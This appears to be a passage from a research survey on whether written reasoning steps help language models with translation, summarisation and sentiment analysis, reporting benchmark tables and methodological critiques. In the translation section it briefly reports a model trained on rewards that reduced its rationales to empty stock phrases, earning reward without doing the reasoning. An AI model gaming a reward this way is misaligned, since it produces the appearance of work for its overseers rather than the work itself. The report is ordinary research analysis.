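| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Claude translating into Persian.

Rajaee and colleagues then examined the rationales. Reasoning models working on mathematics often try an approach, reconsider it and go back. In translation, the models mostly split the source into segments and translated each in turn without going back. The resulting rationales resemble the numbered lists that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. To measure how often the models changed course, the researchers counted the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to mark such changes. Command A Reasoning averaged 1.56 per rationale, DeepSeek-R1 0.11, Gemini 0.012 and Claude 0.006. This is a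 crude measure, since a model can reconsider without using either word, but the numbers are very low.

In another experiment, one model translated using a rationale written by another. Rationales from Claude, the strongest translator of the four models, improved DeepSeek-R1's translations but not Command A Reasoning's.

Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, found that translation scores were nearly the same with and without built-in reasoning. They tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on FLORES-200 from English into ten languages. Direct answers were slightly better on MetricX, usually by less than half a point. Translating into German, the largest model scored 42.8 on BLEU with reasoning and 42.1 without, and 1.09 against 1.07 on MetricX, where lower is better.

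Built-in reasoning did not help in either study. The studies differ over whether it hurt, and much of that difference comes from DeepSeek-R1. About two thirds of that model's loss came from translation into Japanese, Korean and Chinese, where its score fell by 6.5 to 8.9 points. For French and Russian, the drop was less than one point. Because the loss is so concentrated, it could come from something other than poor translation, such as stray text in the reply. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) reports that explanations printed beside a translation can distort metric scores. Without DeepSeek-R1, the losses in the table run from 0.3 to 1.3 points, closer to what Zebaze and colleagues saw.

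The test texts also differ. FLORES-200 consists of single sentences, while WMT24++ has mostly paragraphs, where a model that works through segments in isolation has more chances to lose the connection between them.

### Training on explanations and training on drafts

The sharper disagreement is about training. If general reasoning does not suit translation, a model might still learn a kind that does.

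Rajaee and colleagues built training data from drafts and revisions. Command A Translate, a translation model from the company Cohere, translated 320,000 documents in four passes: a rough draft, a revision for accuracy, a revision for fluency, and a final version. In fewer than 10% of the documents did the final version beat the draft by at least half a MetricX point, and the researchers kept 28,000 of these. Each training rationale contained the full draft, followed only by the sentences that revision had clearly improved. They used the data to fine-tune Command A Reasoning, with these average xCOMET scores:

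| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 |
| Translations only | 81.5 |
| Translations with general rationales | 81.6 |
| Translations with draft-and-revise rationales | 82.0 |

Training on draft-and-revise rationales raised xCOMET scores by 4.7 points, but 4.2 of those points came from the high-quality translations in the data, which helped just as much without the reasoning. Rajaee and colleagues regard the remaining half point as a difference that people notice.

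Zebaze and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to translate from English into Xhosa, a language with little training text. A larger model wrote explanations of how to get from each source sentence to its translation, in six styles based on the habits of human translators. Training with explanations in any of the six styles gave worse results than training on translations alone, by about half a point on both BLEU and MetricX.

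Rajaee and colleagues write that their results do not support this conclusion, but the two studies used different kinds of rationale. When Zebaze and colleagues replaced the explanations with the intermediate outputs of methods such as MAPS and *Translating Step-by-Step*, the trained model improved by up to 3.5 BLEU points and 2 MetricX points over training on translations alone. Those outputs contain attempts at the translation, as do the drafts in Rajaee and colleagues' study. The general rationales in Rajaee and colleagues' table added only 0.1 point.

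Zebaze and colleagues also tested why drafts help. For each sentence, they used a quality metric to pick the best translation from the original target and the drafts in the rationales, then trained on that translation with no rationale. For the methods that produce full drafts, this generally worked better than training with the rationales, so the drafts had helped mainly by giving the model better translations to learn from.

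The same explanation fits a result in the other study, by Rajaee and colleagues. When they used weaker target translations, the draft-and-revise rationales had a larger advantage over general ones, of 1.0 and 1.6 points. The drafts in those rationales still came from the strong translation model, so the rationales contained better translations than the targets.

In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026) study models that translate with the help of similar sentences that people have already translated, as professional translators do with a stored archive. The rationale first lists matching fragments, such as "raised funds" with "a levé des fonds". These fragments improved the translation in about 14 of 16 subject areas. Adding a draft translation to the rationale lowered the quality, except in a subject area that the training data did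 not cover.

A language model wrote the drafts in this study, while the target translations came from public collections of parallel text. If the drafts were worse than the targets, a model could learn nothing from them, as the results of Zebaze and colleagues would predict. The fragments, however, added new information because they came from earlier translations of similar text.

### Errors in the written steps

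Wu and colleagues suspected that mistakes in the analysis carry through to the translation. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, looked for such mistakes in the rationales of two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The models translated 100 FLORES sentences from English into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 checked every step five times, and an error counted if at least three checks found it.

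By this measure, 73% of Qwen3-8B's rationales and 80% of Ministral's contained an error. In the sentence about a chick's down, Qwen3-8B chose the Spanish word "plumilla" (a pen nib) instead of "plumón" (down feathers), and the wrong word appeared in the translation.

Because a strict judge may flag errors that aren't real, bilingual specialists reviewed a sample of Qwen3-8B's translations into Urdu and Spanish. For Urdu, they confirmed 93% of the errors and found serious mistakes in all 30 translations. For Spanish, they confirmed only half of the errors and accepted 24 of the 30 translations. Some of the complaints they rejected were about reasonable choices or ambiguities in the English.

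Bao and Carpuat next edited the rationales and had the models translate again from the edited versions. If a translation follows from its rationale, removing a wrong step should correct the translation. Deleting the step or adding a note of doubt removed fewer than 7% of Qwen3-8B's errors but 41% to 60% of Ministral's.

Deleting the wrong step and having the model rewrite the rest of the rationale removed more than half of Qwen3-8B's errors. But the new text introduced other problems, and the COMET score for Japanese fell by as much as 16 points. The best results came from rationales that the model wrote after seeing the reference translation, which isn't possible when the translation is unknown.

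Much of Qwen3-8B's translation therefore seems not to depend on the individual steps it writes down. In the rotation puzzles, by contrast, a model without its written steps could do no better than guess. Both models are small, and larger ones may use their written steps differently.

### Matching the steps to the difficulty

The averages so far mix easy sentences with hard ones. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, separated them. They trained three versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. One learned from translations alone, one learned to write general reasoning first, and one learned reasoning that takes account of the subject area, such as law or medicine. "Familiar" texts came from subject areas in the training data. The scores average BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi:

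| Texts | Translations only | General steps | Steps with subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, easy | 64.9 | 61.5 | 67.4 |
| Familiar, hard | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.7 |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 67.5 | 66.6 | 69.8 |
| Unfamiliar, hard | 59.1 | 60.6 | 62.5 |

General steps helped only on hard texts from unfamiliar subject areas. Steps that considered the subject area helped on all texts, which is similar to the early finding that ChatGPT translated news better when the prompt identified it as news. These steps also made the output much longer. On easy texts from familiar areas, the model wrote 558 tokens with them and 13 without any steps, and scored 2.5 points higher with them.

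To shorten the reasoning, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of each training text by its sentence structure, rare words, differences in grammar and dependence on context. GPT-4o then cut the rationale to a brief check for easy texts and left it long for hard ones. After training on about 7,000 such examples, and then on rewards for good translations, the model averaged 66.3 on familiar subject areas and wrote 274 tokens per text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.4 with 586 tokens. A model of the same size trained only on translations scored 65.5, so the written steps added 0.8 points.

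The same study trained a model without examples of reasoning to imitate, rewarding only its format and its translations. Its translations improved, but its rationales shrank to stock phrases because it could earn the reward without working anything out. Three of these phrases made up about 73% of the rationales for Chinese to English, and the shortest was "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English."

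More reasoning does not reliably improve translation. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* compared the number of reasoning tokens with the improvement in COMET and BLEU. The improvement rose with the number of tokens for one Qwen3 model, but the relationship was weak or negative for DeepSeek-V3.2 and K2-Think-V2.

### Better judges and the systems of 2026

Much of this evidence rests on learned metrics, which have become less reliable. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings of 24,000 translated segments. In comparisons between two translations, xCOMET agreed with the human ratings 44.9% of the time, hardly better than a version of BLEU at 43.7%. A language model acting as judge agreed 50.6% of the time.

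They also had people mark one system's errors on two test sets. In nine major languages, 15.8% of the WMT24 segments contained a major error, against 24.0% for WMT26. They argue that when errors are that rare, differences in xCOMET depend more on which wording the metric scores higher. Several of them also co-wrote the study by Rajaee and colleagues, which relied on xCOMET and the WMT24 texts. The smaller losses in that study, such as Claude's 0.3 points, may therefore not be real drops in quality.

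Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, also found that reasoning first barely improved how well a model judged translations. They took strong translations from the previous year's competition and measured how well each metric's ranking matched the human one, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing translations in pairs, scored 22.4 for Chinese and 30.6 for Russian when it gave its verdict directly, and 23.1 and 30.8 when it reasoned first. The best learned metric scored 5.2 and 8.6.

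People decide the result of the WMT competition (WMT, 2026). For the 2026 round, annotators marked more than 560,000 errors in the output of 48 systems (*In the Blind*, 2026).

Cohere's North Small Translate (Kocmi and colleagues) gives direct answers by default, because long reasoning is too slow for routine use. In an optional mode, the model drafts a translation, marks its errors and corrects them. This mode raised the score on the WMT26 texts from 83.6 to 84.4, as judged by GPT-5.6, but slightly lowered the scores for following a glossary and for translating very long documents. Cohere did not use it in its WMT26 entry.

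The University of Amsterdam entry, by Wu, Troshin and colleagues, expands the "translate again" idea from the same laboratory. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a text eight times, improving on the previous version each time, and Gemini picks the best version by comparing them in pairs. Neither model analyses the source before translating.

The strongest evidence in favour of built-in reasoning is also recent. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, ran ten models with reasoning on and off, on four groups of tests that include many languages with little training text. All ten scored higher with reasoning on, by two separate measures. TransRubric averages the verdicts of a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and GEMBA uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The results for five of the ten were:

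| Model | TransRubric, off | TransRubric, on | Gain | GEMBA, off | GEMBA, on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 | 94.1 | +9.8 | 79.0 | 82.7 | +3.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.0 | 92.1 | +6.1 | 81.5 | 82.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.0 | 91.5 | +3.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9 | 84.8 | +8.9 | 75.7 | 77.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.0 | 61.6 | +1.7 | 61.6 | 63.1 | +1.4 |

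The TransRubric gains are probably overstated. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges, so it scored its own translations, and its score with reasoning was the highest. The GEMBA gains are smaller but all positive. Tencent was also promoting a translation model that answers without reasoning, so a bias towards reasoning would have worked against its own product.

For Kimi-K3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but not Qwen3.8-Max, reasoning raised TransRubric scores most where direct translation was weakest. Kimi's score rose by 2.0 points for translation between English and 31 other major languages, and by 14.0 points between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan, Uyghur and Cantonese. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that general steps help with hard, unfamiliar texts. But the judges' scores conflicted on the larger gain, as Kimi's GEMBA score on the same texts fell from 68.5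 to 68.1.

These results may differ from those of Rajaee and colleagues for at least three reasons. The models are a generation newer, the judges are more sensitive than xCOMET, and the tests include harder languages. *Hy-MT3* changes all three at once, so it cannot show which one matters. In its tests, reasoning typically took from several times to more than ten times the computing power of a direct answer. Tencent's model, which is trained for translation and answers directly, averaged 88.5 on TransRubric, ahead of seven of the ten models with reasoning on.

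## Summarisation

A summariser has to decide what matters in a text, put it briefly and add nothing that the text does not support. These aims conflict because each extra fact makes the summary longer, and packing several facts into one sentence makes it easier to distort one.

Written steps are less necessary in summarisation than in arithmetic, because the prompt already contains every fact the model needs and there is usually nothing to calculate. They might still help the model choose content, since it can list the main points and write the summary from that list. But as in translation, the model can do some of the work while writing a direct answer.

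### Scoring a summary

Most of the studies below use some of these scores:

- *ROUGE* counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human reference, much as BLEU does for translations. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.
- *BERTScore* uses a language model to compare the words of the two texts by meaning, so a synonym can count as a match.
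- *SummaC* estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the summary follows from the source.
- *AlignScore* is a model trained to judge whether one text supports the information in another.
- *Human ratings* are usually marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness, conciseness and *faithfulness*, which means that the source supports every claim in the summary.

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with a reference summary, so a good summary that includes different facts can score badly. SummaC and AlignScore compare the summary with the source instead. They don't measure coverage, so a summary that leaves out everything important can still score highly.

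### Four questions about a news story

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, applied chain-of-thought prompting to news summaries with a method called SumCoT. It uses two prompts. The first contains the article and four questions about its entities (such as people and places), dates, events and result. The second repeats the article and questions, adds the model's answers, and ends with "Let's integrate the above information and summarize the article:".

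One article was about Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois. GPT-3's direct summary described photos of him in prison with white hair and mentioned his 14-year sentence. The SumCoT summary covered his arrest in 2008 for trying to sell Barack Obama's Senate seat, his removal from office in 2009 and his lawyers' appeal in 2014. It had more dates and events but left out the photos, which may have been the reason for the article.

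On 200 articles from CNN/DailyMail, SumCoT raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 34.25 to 38.67. On 200 from BBC XSum, where each summary is a single sentence, it raised the score from 25.42 to 30.19. Wang and colleagues report improvements of 4.33 and 4.77 points over the best earlier results. The best earlier result on CNN/DailyMail came from a different model, T5, and the gain over GPT-3's direct answers was 4.42 points.

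These gains depend heavily on the reference summaries. Three news experts wrote new ones for the test, following a protocol that required an entity, a date, an event and a result wherever the article had them. SumCoT's questions cover the same four elements, so the prompt steered the model towards the experts' template, and ROUGE-L measured how closely the model's summaries matched theirs.

The choice of references mattered more than the written steps. With the original references, GPT-3's direct summaries scored 27.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 15.86 on XSum. The new references alone raised those scores by 6.7 and 9.6 points.

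Human raters also preferred the SumCoT summaries. On a scale from −3 to 3, with the expert's summary set at 0, SumCoT raised relevance on CNN/DailyMail from −0.72 to −0.28. It also improved fluency, coherence and consistency. The gain is therefore not just an effect of scoring with ROUGE, but the raters still compared each summary with one built around the four elements.

A later study, *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), offers a partial check with the original references. It gave GPT-4.1 a news prompt with nearly the same four elements. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, this prompt scored 20.9 on ROUGE, against 21.3 for a plain prompt. The study is not a replication, because it used a newer model and told it to identify the elements "internally", without writing them down. Still, the result suggests that attending to these elements helps little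 when the references do not follow the template.

The extraction step also introduced errors. Fewer than half of the dates GPT-3 extracted matched those that human annotators considered important, and some were not in the article. Only about half of the extracted dates reached the final summary. Smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly extract the elements.

### Adding detail without adding words

*From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) used written steps to control how much detail a summary contains. Its Chain of Density prompt has GPT-4 write five summaries of the same article in a single reply. The first is deliberately vague and about 80 words long. For each of the next four, the model names one to three missing entities and rewrites the summary to include them without making it longer. It must make room by merging and shortening sentences, without dropping any entity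 already there.

In one example, the first summary describes a collision between the drivers Jenson Button and Pastor Maldonado at the Chinese Grand Prix, and uses many words to say that both cars were damaged. The fifth also includes the lap of the crash (49), Button's five-second penalty and two penalty points on his licence, and which drivers lapped whom.

Each step here produces a complete summary, so the method is closer to revising a draft, as in the "translate again" control for translation, than to working towards an answer.

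Four members of the team read all five summaries for each of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and chose the best. GPT-4 also rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

| Step | Tokens | Entities per token | Share of first-place votes (%) | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.089 | 8.3 | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.129 | 30.8 | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.148 | 23.0 | 4.67 | 4.84 |
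| 4 | 69 | 0.158 | 22.5 | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.167 | 15.5 | 4.73 | 4.61 |

Human-written summaries had 0.151 entities per token, and GPT-4's summaries from a plain prompt had 0.122. Because 61% of the votes went to summaries from the third step or later, Adams and colleagues infer that people prefer summaries nearly as dense as human-written ones and denser than those from a plain prompt.

The votes are weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because three of the five steps would get 60% of the votes if people chose at random. The clearest result is that few people liked the first summary, which the prompt had made vague on purpose. The second step was the most popular, and its density is close to that of the plain prompt. The voters also disagreed a good deal, with an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They never saw the plain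 summaries, so the experiment does not measure a gain over a direct answer.

"From Sparse to Dense", in which GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites a summary to add detail without making it longer, shows that too much detail can make a summary less coherent. GPT-4's ratings for informativeness levelled off at the fourth step, while those for coherence fell at every step. In a summary of a cyberattack on the television network TV5Monde, one rewrite squeezed the attack and the name of the director who confirmed it into an awkward phrase, and the added facts about the network's audience did not make up for it. Readers preferred the rewrite of a football story that shortened "a potential route back into the game" to "a comeback" and used the space to name the goalscorers.

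### Eight prompts and three reasoning models

The comparison by Yuan and Zhang covers much more ground. They used eight datasets: news articles, chat dialogues, Reddit posts, how-to guides, scientific papers, groups of related news stories, book chapters and tables from scientific papers. From each they took 100 documents. GPT-4.1 summarised them with a plain prompt and with eight others, which fall into three groups:

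- *Extra material first*. The model considers the key elements, extracts important sentences, answers questions about the text, or cites sentences that support its summary.
- *Structure first*. The model writes a plan, or divides the text into chunks and summarises each one.
- *Several attempts*. The model criticises and revises a draft, or writes three summaries and a judge picks the best.

They also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. The average scores for some of the methods, with no examples in the prompt and with two, were:

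| Method | ROUGE, no examples | ROUGE, two examples | BERTScore, no examples | BERTScore, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.2 | 21.6 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 17.5 | 21.4 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| Criticise and revise | 19.8 | 21.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Best of three | 19.9 | 21.0 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 82.5 | 83.6 |

Without examples, the two methods that make several attempts scored highest, but they beat a plain prompt by at most 0.7 points on ROUGE and 1.0 on BERTScore. With two examples, the plain prompt matched revision on ROUGE but still scored lower on BERTScore. The examples probably helped because they showed the model how long the reference summaries were and what they covered, which is much of what ROUGE measures.

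The method called chain-of-thought asks the model to identify the key elements internally, so its scores are weak evidence about written steps. The methods with separate stages are better evidence, and one of their failures shows how a stage can make a summary worse. A guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends a length of two to three inches for cooking but allows longer pieces for eating raw. When GPT-4.1 summarised the guide in chunks and then merged the results, the summary gave two to three inches as the rule for all sticks. When it extracted key sentences first, the summary left out the final cutting step. With the plain prompt, the summary kept the distinction between cooked and raw sticks because the model had the whole text in view as it wrote.

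### Quality against faithfulness

Yuan and Zhang found that methods with a high BERTScore tended to have a low AlignScore. The correlation was −0.685 (p = 0.014) across 12 methods (nine prompts for GPT-4.1 and three reasoning models). They describe this as a trade-off between summary quality and faithfulness. Elaborate prompts brought summaries closer to the references but weakened their grounding in the source, while reasoning models did the opposite.

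The correlation depends largely on the difference between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models. Among the nine GPT-4.1 prompts, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.3, too weak to distinguish from zero with nine points. The plain prompt does not fit the trade-off either. Its AlignScore without examples was 72.2, almost the same as GPT-5's 72.9, and its BERTScore was 2.7 points higher.

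Some of the AlignScore results are also hard to believe. On news articles, the plain prompt scored 83.5 and the best-of-three method scored 6.4, even though the best-of-three method chooses among summaries written with the plain prompt. Their SummaC scores were 45.5 and 40.4. This dataset accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the two methods' average AlignScores. The faithfulness scores listed for the chain-of-thought prompt are identical with and without examples on all eight datasets, which is probably a copying error.

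Two PhD students rated the summaries from five of the systems on three of the datasets, with these average marks out of 5:

| System | Conciseness | Completeness | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.03 | 3.82 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| Best of three | 4.20 | 3.72 | 4.27 | 4.06 |
| Summarise in chunks | 3.77 | 3.83 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Extract sentences first | 4.42 | 2.77 | 3.98 | 3.72 |
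| GPT-5 | 3.17 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.02 |

The raters saw no loss of faithfulness in the best-of-three summaries. Their marks showed a trade-off between completeness and conciseness. GPT-5 left out the least and wrote the most, while extracting sentences first had the opposite effect. On average, GPT-5 and the plain prompt tied. A GPT-based judge, by contrast, gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, a range too narrow to distinguish them.

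### Does longer reasoning help?

Yuan and Zhang then varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. As effort rose, AlignScore fell clearly and SummaC fell slightly, while ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. They suggest that a model that reasons for too long starts filling gaps in the source instead of compressing it.

The same experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a mixed picture. The faithfulness scores with three limits on reasoning, in tokens, were:

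| Reasoning budget | News, SummaC | News, AlignScore | Papers, SummaC | Papers, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 87.8 |
| 256 | 32.8 | 61.6 | 47.6 | 97.6 |
| 1,024 | 31.8 | 52.8 | 53.2 | 74.7 |

A short period of reasoning gave the best AlignScore on both kinds of text. On scientific papers, the largest reasoning budget gave the best SummaC score but the worst AlignScore. ROUGE on the papers also dropped, from 22.8 with no reasoning to 19.5 with the largest budget.

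With 100 documents per dataset and a single run of each method, differences of about a point may be due to chance. The documents were in English, and nearly all the models came from OpenAI. The results support the claim that more reasoning does not reliably improve a summary, but they are too noisy to show that it generally makes one less faithful.

### Conversations, and what counts as complete

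A larger study, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this account and conflicts with another part. It tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from everyday chats to long meetings. The researchers first listed the key facts in each conversation. They measured completeness as the share of those facts that the summary contains, conciseness as the share of the summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's claims that the conversation supports.

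Reasoning models did better on completeness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.7% and 83.4% on these measures, compared with 60.1% and 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning. On faithfulness, R1 scored slightly lower than V3, at 95.7% against 96.2%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% against 95.3% for the version without reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-4o were almost equal on faithfulness, at 96.4% and 96.3%.

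Yuan and Zhang found reasoning models to be the most faithful, but they compared GPT-4.1 with separately trained models. The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs are closer to a test of reasoning itself, and in those pairs reasoning lowered faithfulness by 0.5 to 1.4 points. DeepSeek's loss was small next to its 11.6-point gain in completeness, though an invented claim in a medical summary may do more harm than a missing one.

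The gain in completeness may be somewhat inflated. Gemini 3 Pro, itself a reasoning model, extracted the key facts and then reviewed its own list. The researchers checked only the facts it rejected, so about 94% of the final list went in without a human check. If reasoning models tend to agree on what is important, a list made by one of them will favour the others.

Longer reasoning did not reliably give better summaries here either. Some models reasoned about as long on simple conversations as on complex ones, or even longer.

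An earlier comparison, *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often wrote longer and less factually consistent summaries of chats, customer-service calls and meetings than models without reasoning. The results on length conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues at least partly because the two studies used different measures. Zhou and colleagues count a long summary as concise if every sentence contains a key fact, whereas Jin and colleagues relied partly on overlap with reference summaries, which average only about 20 tokens in two of their test sets.

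Vectara, which sells software for detecting invented claims, found a similar pattern when it ranked models by how faithful their summaries were. On more than 7,700 articles, its detector flagged over 10% of the summaries from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but only 3.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model built for speed. The ranking compares different models, so it cannot show that reasoning caused the difference.

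### Written steps in the models of 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of step-by-step prompting in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. In the chain-of-thought version, the model listed the three to five most important claims in the source, found evidence for each, and wrote the summary from that list. In the self-correction version, it wrote a draft, looked for errors and omissions, and revised.

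Human raters judged 120 documents without knowing who or what had written each summary. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the human summary won, so a lower number is better for the models:

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 75 | 74 | 50 | 53 |
| Detailed instructions | 71 | 68 | 42 | 49 |
| Detailed instructions and chain-of-thought | 66 | 65 | 42 | 54 |
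| Detailed instructions and self-correction | 69 | 64 | 44 | 56 |

Listing the claims first made the models' summaries a little more informative and faithful to the source, and a little less concise. These shifts of three to five points on 120 documents could be partly chance, but the direction is plausible, since a list of claims with evidence gives the model more to include. The gain in faithfulness is the opposite of what the trade-off would imply for a prompt with explicit steps.

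The human summaries still won about two thirds of the comparisons on content. Replacing the one-sentence instruction with detailed ones describing the kind of summary wanted raised the models' scores by four points for informativeness and six for faithfulness. Adding written steps to those instructions raised the scores by a further five and three points respectively. A team that uses a one-line prompt could therefore improve its summaries about as much by describing what it wants as by adding a reasoning stage, without paying for the extra text the model writes.

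## Sentiment analysis

Unlike a translation or a summary, a sentiment label is often a single word, so a model that answers directly has no earlier output to build on. Written steps should help when a question requires several inferences, but many sentiment questions require almost none. Sprague and colleagues found much smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in text classification, which includes sentiment analysis, than in mathematics and logic.

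### Three tasks

- *Overall polarity* is whether a whole text is positive or negative. "The film was a delight from start to finish" is positive.
- *Aspect-based sentiment* is the attitude to one named thing. "The laptop is badly built, but the battery lasts all day" is positive about the battery and negative about the build.
- *Implicit sentiment* is an attitude that no opinion word expresses, as in "Try the tandoori salmon!"

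Identifying overall polarity is close to recognition, because a word like "delight" is enough to decide it. Aspect-based sentiment analysis also requires matching each opinion to its target. Implicit sentiment is the most likely to need inference. If a sentence urges others to order the salmon, for example, the reader has to work out why. In *Reasoning Implicit Sentiment with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 20 existing sentiment classifiers on that sentence, and almost all of them labelled it neutral.

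Most studies report an *F1 score* from 0 to 100. For each label, it combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of texts deserving the label that it finds. *Macro-F1* averages these scores with equal weight for every label, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one.

### Aspect, then opinion, then polarity

Fei and colleagues built a method for implicit sentiment called THOR, short for "three-hop reasoning". It asks three questions in a row, and each prompt includes the previous answers:

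1. Which aspect of the target does the sentence possibly mention? For the salmon, the answer is its taste.
2. What is the implicit opinion of that aspect, based on common sense, and why? The taste is good and the dish is worth trying.
3. Given that opinion, what is the polarity? It is positive.

At each step the model produces several answers, and THOR carries forward the one on which they agree most. This voting is called *self-consistency*.

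The test data were restaurant and laptop reviews, sorted into explicit and implicit sentiment. The like-for-like comparison uses Flan-T5, an open model from Google, with 11 billion parameters. Its F1 scores were:

| Method | Restaurants, all | Restaurants, implicit | Laptops, all | Laptops, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 57.1 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Prompted, "Let's think step by step" | 56.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 | 35.7 |
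| Prompted, THOR | 61.9 | 52.8 | 58.3 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuned, direct answer | 84.7 | 75.1 | 82.4 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuned, THOR | 87.5 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| Fine-tuned, THOR without voting | 86.0 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 80.3 |

On implicit sentiment, THOR added about 7 points without training and about 4 with it, while the general instruction to think step by step added only 2. Part of THOR's gain comes from voting, which the direct answer did not use. Without voting, the fine-tuned model's gain on implicit sentiment shrank to 2.6 points for restaurants and 1.4 for laptops.

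Fei and colleagues' best-known figure is an improvement of 51 points, but it compares GPT-3 using THOR with a much smaller BERT-based model that had 110 million parameters and no training on the task. Most of that difference could come from the choice of model. They also compared GPT-3 and ChatGPT with and without THOR on 100 sentences. Both models already did very well on the 50 sentences with explicit sentiment, where THOR added little, but they improved considerably with THOR on the 50 with implicit sentiment.

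Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, later ran THOR on the same two collections of reviews with three other models. They also compared worked examples that showed only the answers with ones that showed the steps. Showing the steps raised F1 by 2.8 to 9.4 points on implicit sentiment and by 5.4 to 7.7 points on the full sets, so the gain was not confined to sentences without opinion words.

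Voting over ordinary chain-of-thought answers beat THOR on implicit sentiment with both Llama models, though not with GPT-3.5. This again suggests that asking the model several times accounts for much of the gain. The absolute scores should be read with caution, because Ren and colleagues list the same system at 71.6 on implicit restaurant reviews in one place and 90.2 in another.

### A minimal effect

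Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same collections of reviews. They picked longer reviews that mention at least two aspects and change sentiment at least twice, and asked models for the overall sentiment. In the chain-of-thought version, the model first described the sentiment towards each aspect in turn. They tested Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 1 to 18 worked examples.

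Reasoning steps helped the smallest model most. With one example in the prompt, they raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on implicit laptop reviews from 24% to 62%. The effect was minimal for the larger models, though Gemma 2 27B gained 18 points on explicit restaurant reviews with one example. The effect faded as the prompt gained examples, and with 18 examples the 27B model gained nothing on those reviews. One example may not be enough to show a small model the task, and a written rationale makes the example more informative.

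Zheng and colleagues attribute the small effect to the ease of the task, since direct answers already scored above 95%. However, the reviews had labels for each aspect but none for the review as a whole, so the researchers created the overall labels by a weighted vote over the models' own answers. Larger models had more weight, so their high accuracy partly reflects agreement with their own answers.

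The researchers ran two further tests to see where the answers come from. In the first, they swapped neighbouring words in the review, which should mostly leave the answer unchanged if the model only recognises opinion words. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions before and after, agreement averaged 0.67 for explicit reviews and 0.54 for implicit ones. Word order therefore mattered more where the sentiment was implicit, as one would expect if those reviews require more than recognising opinion words.

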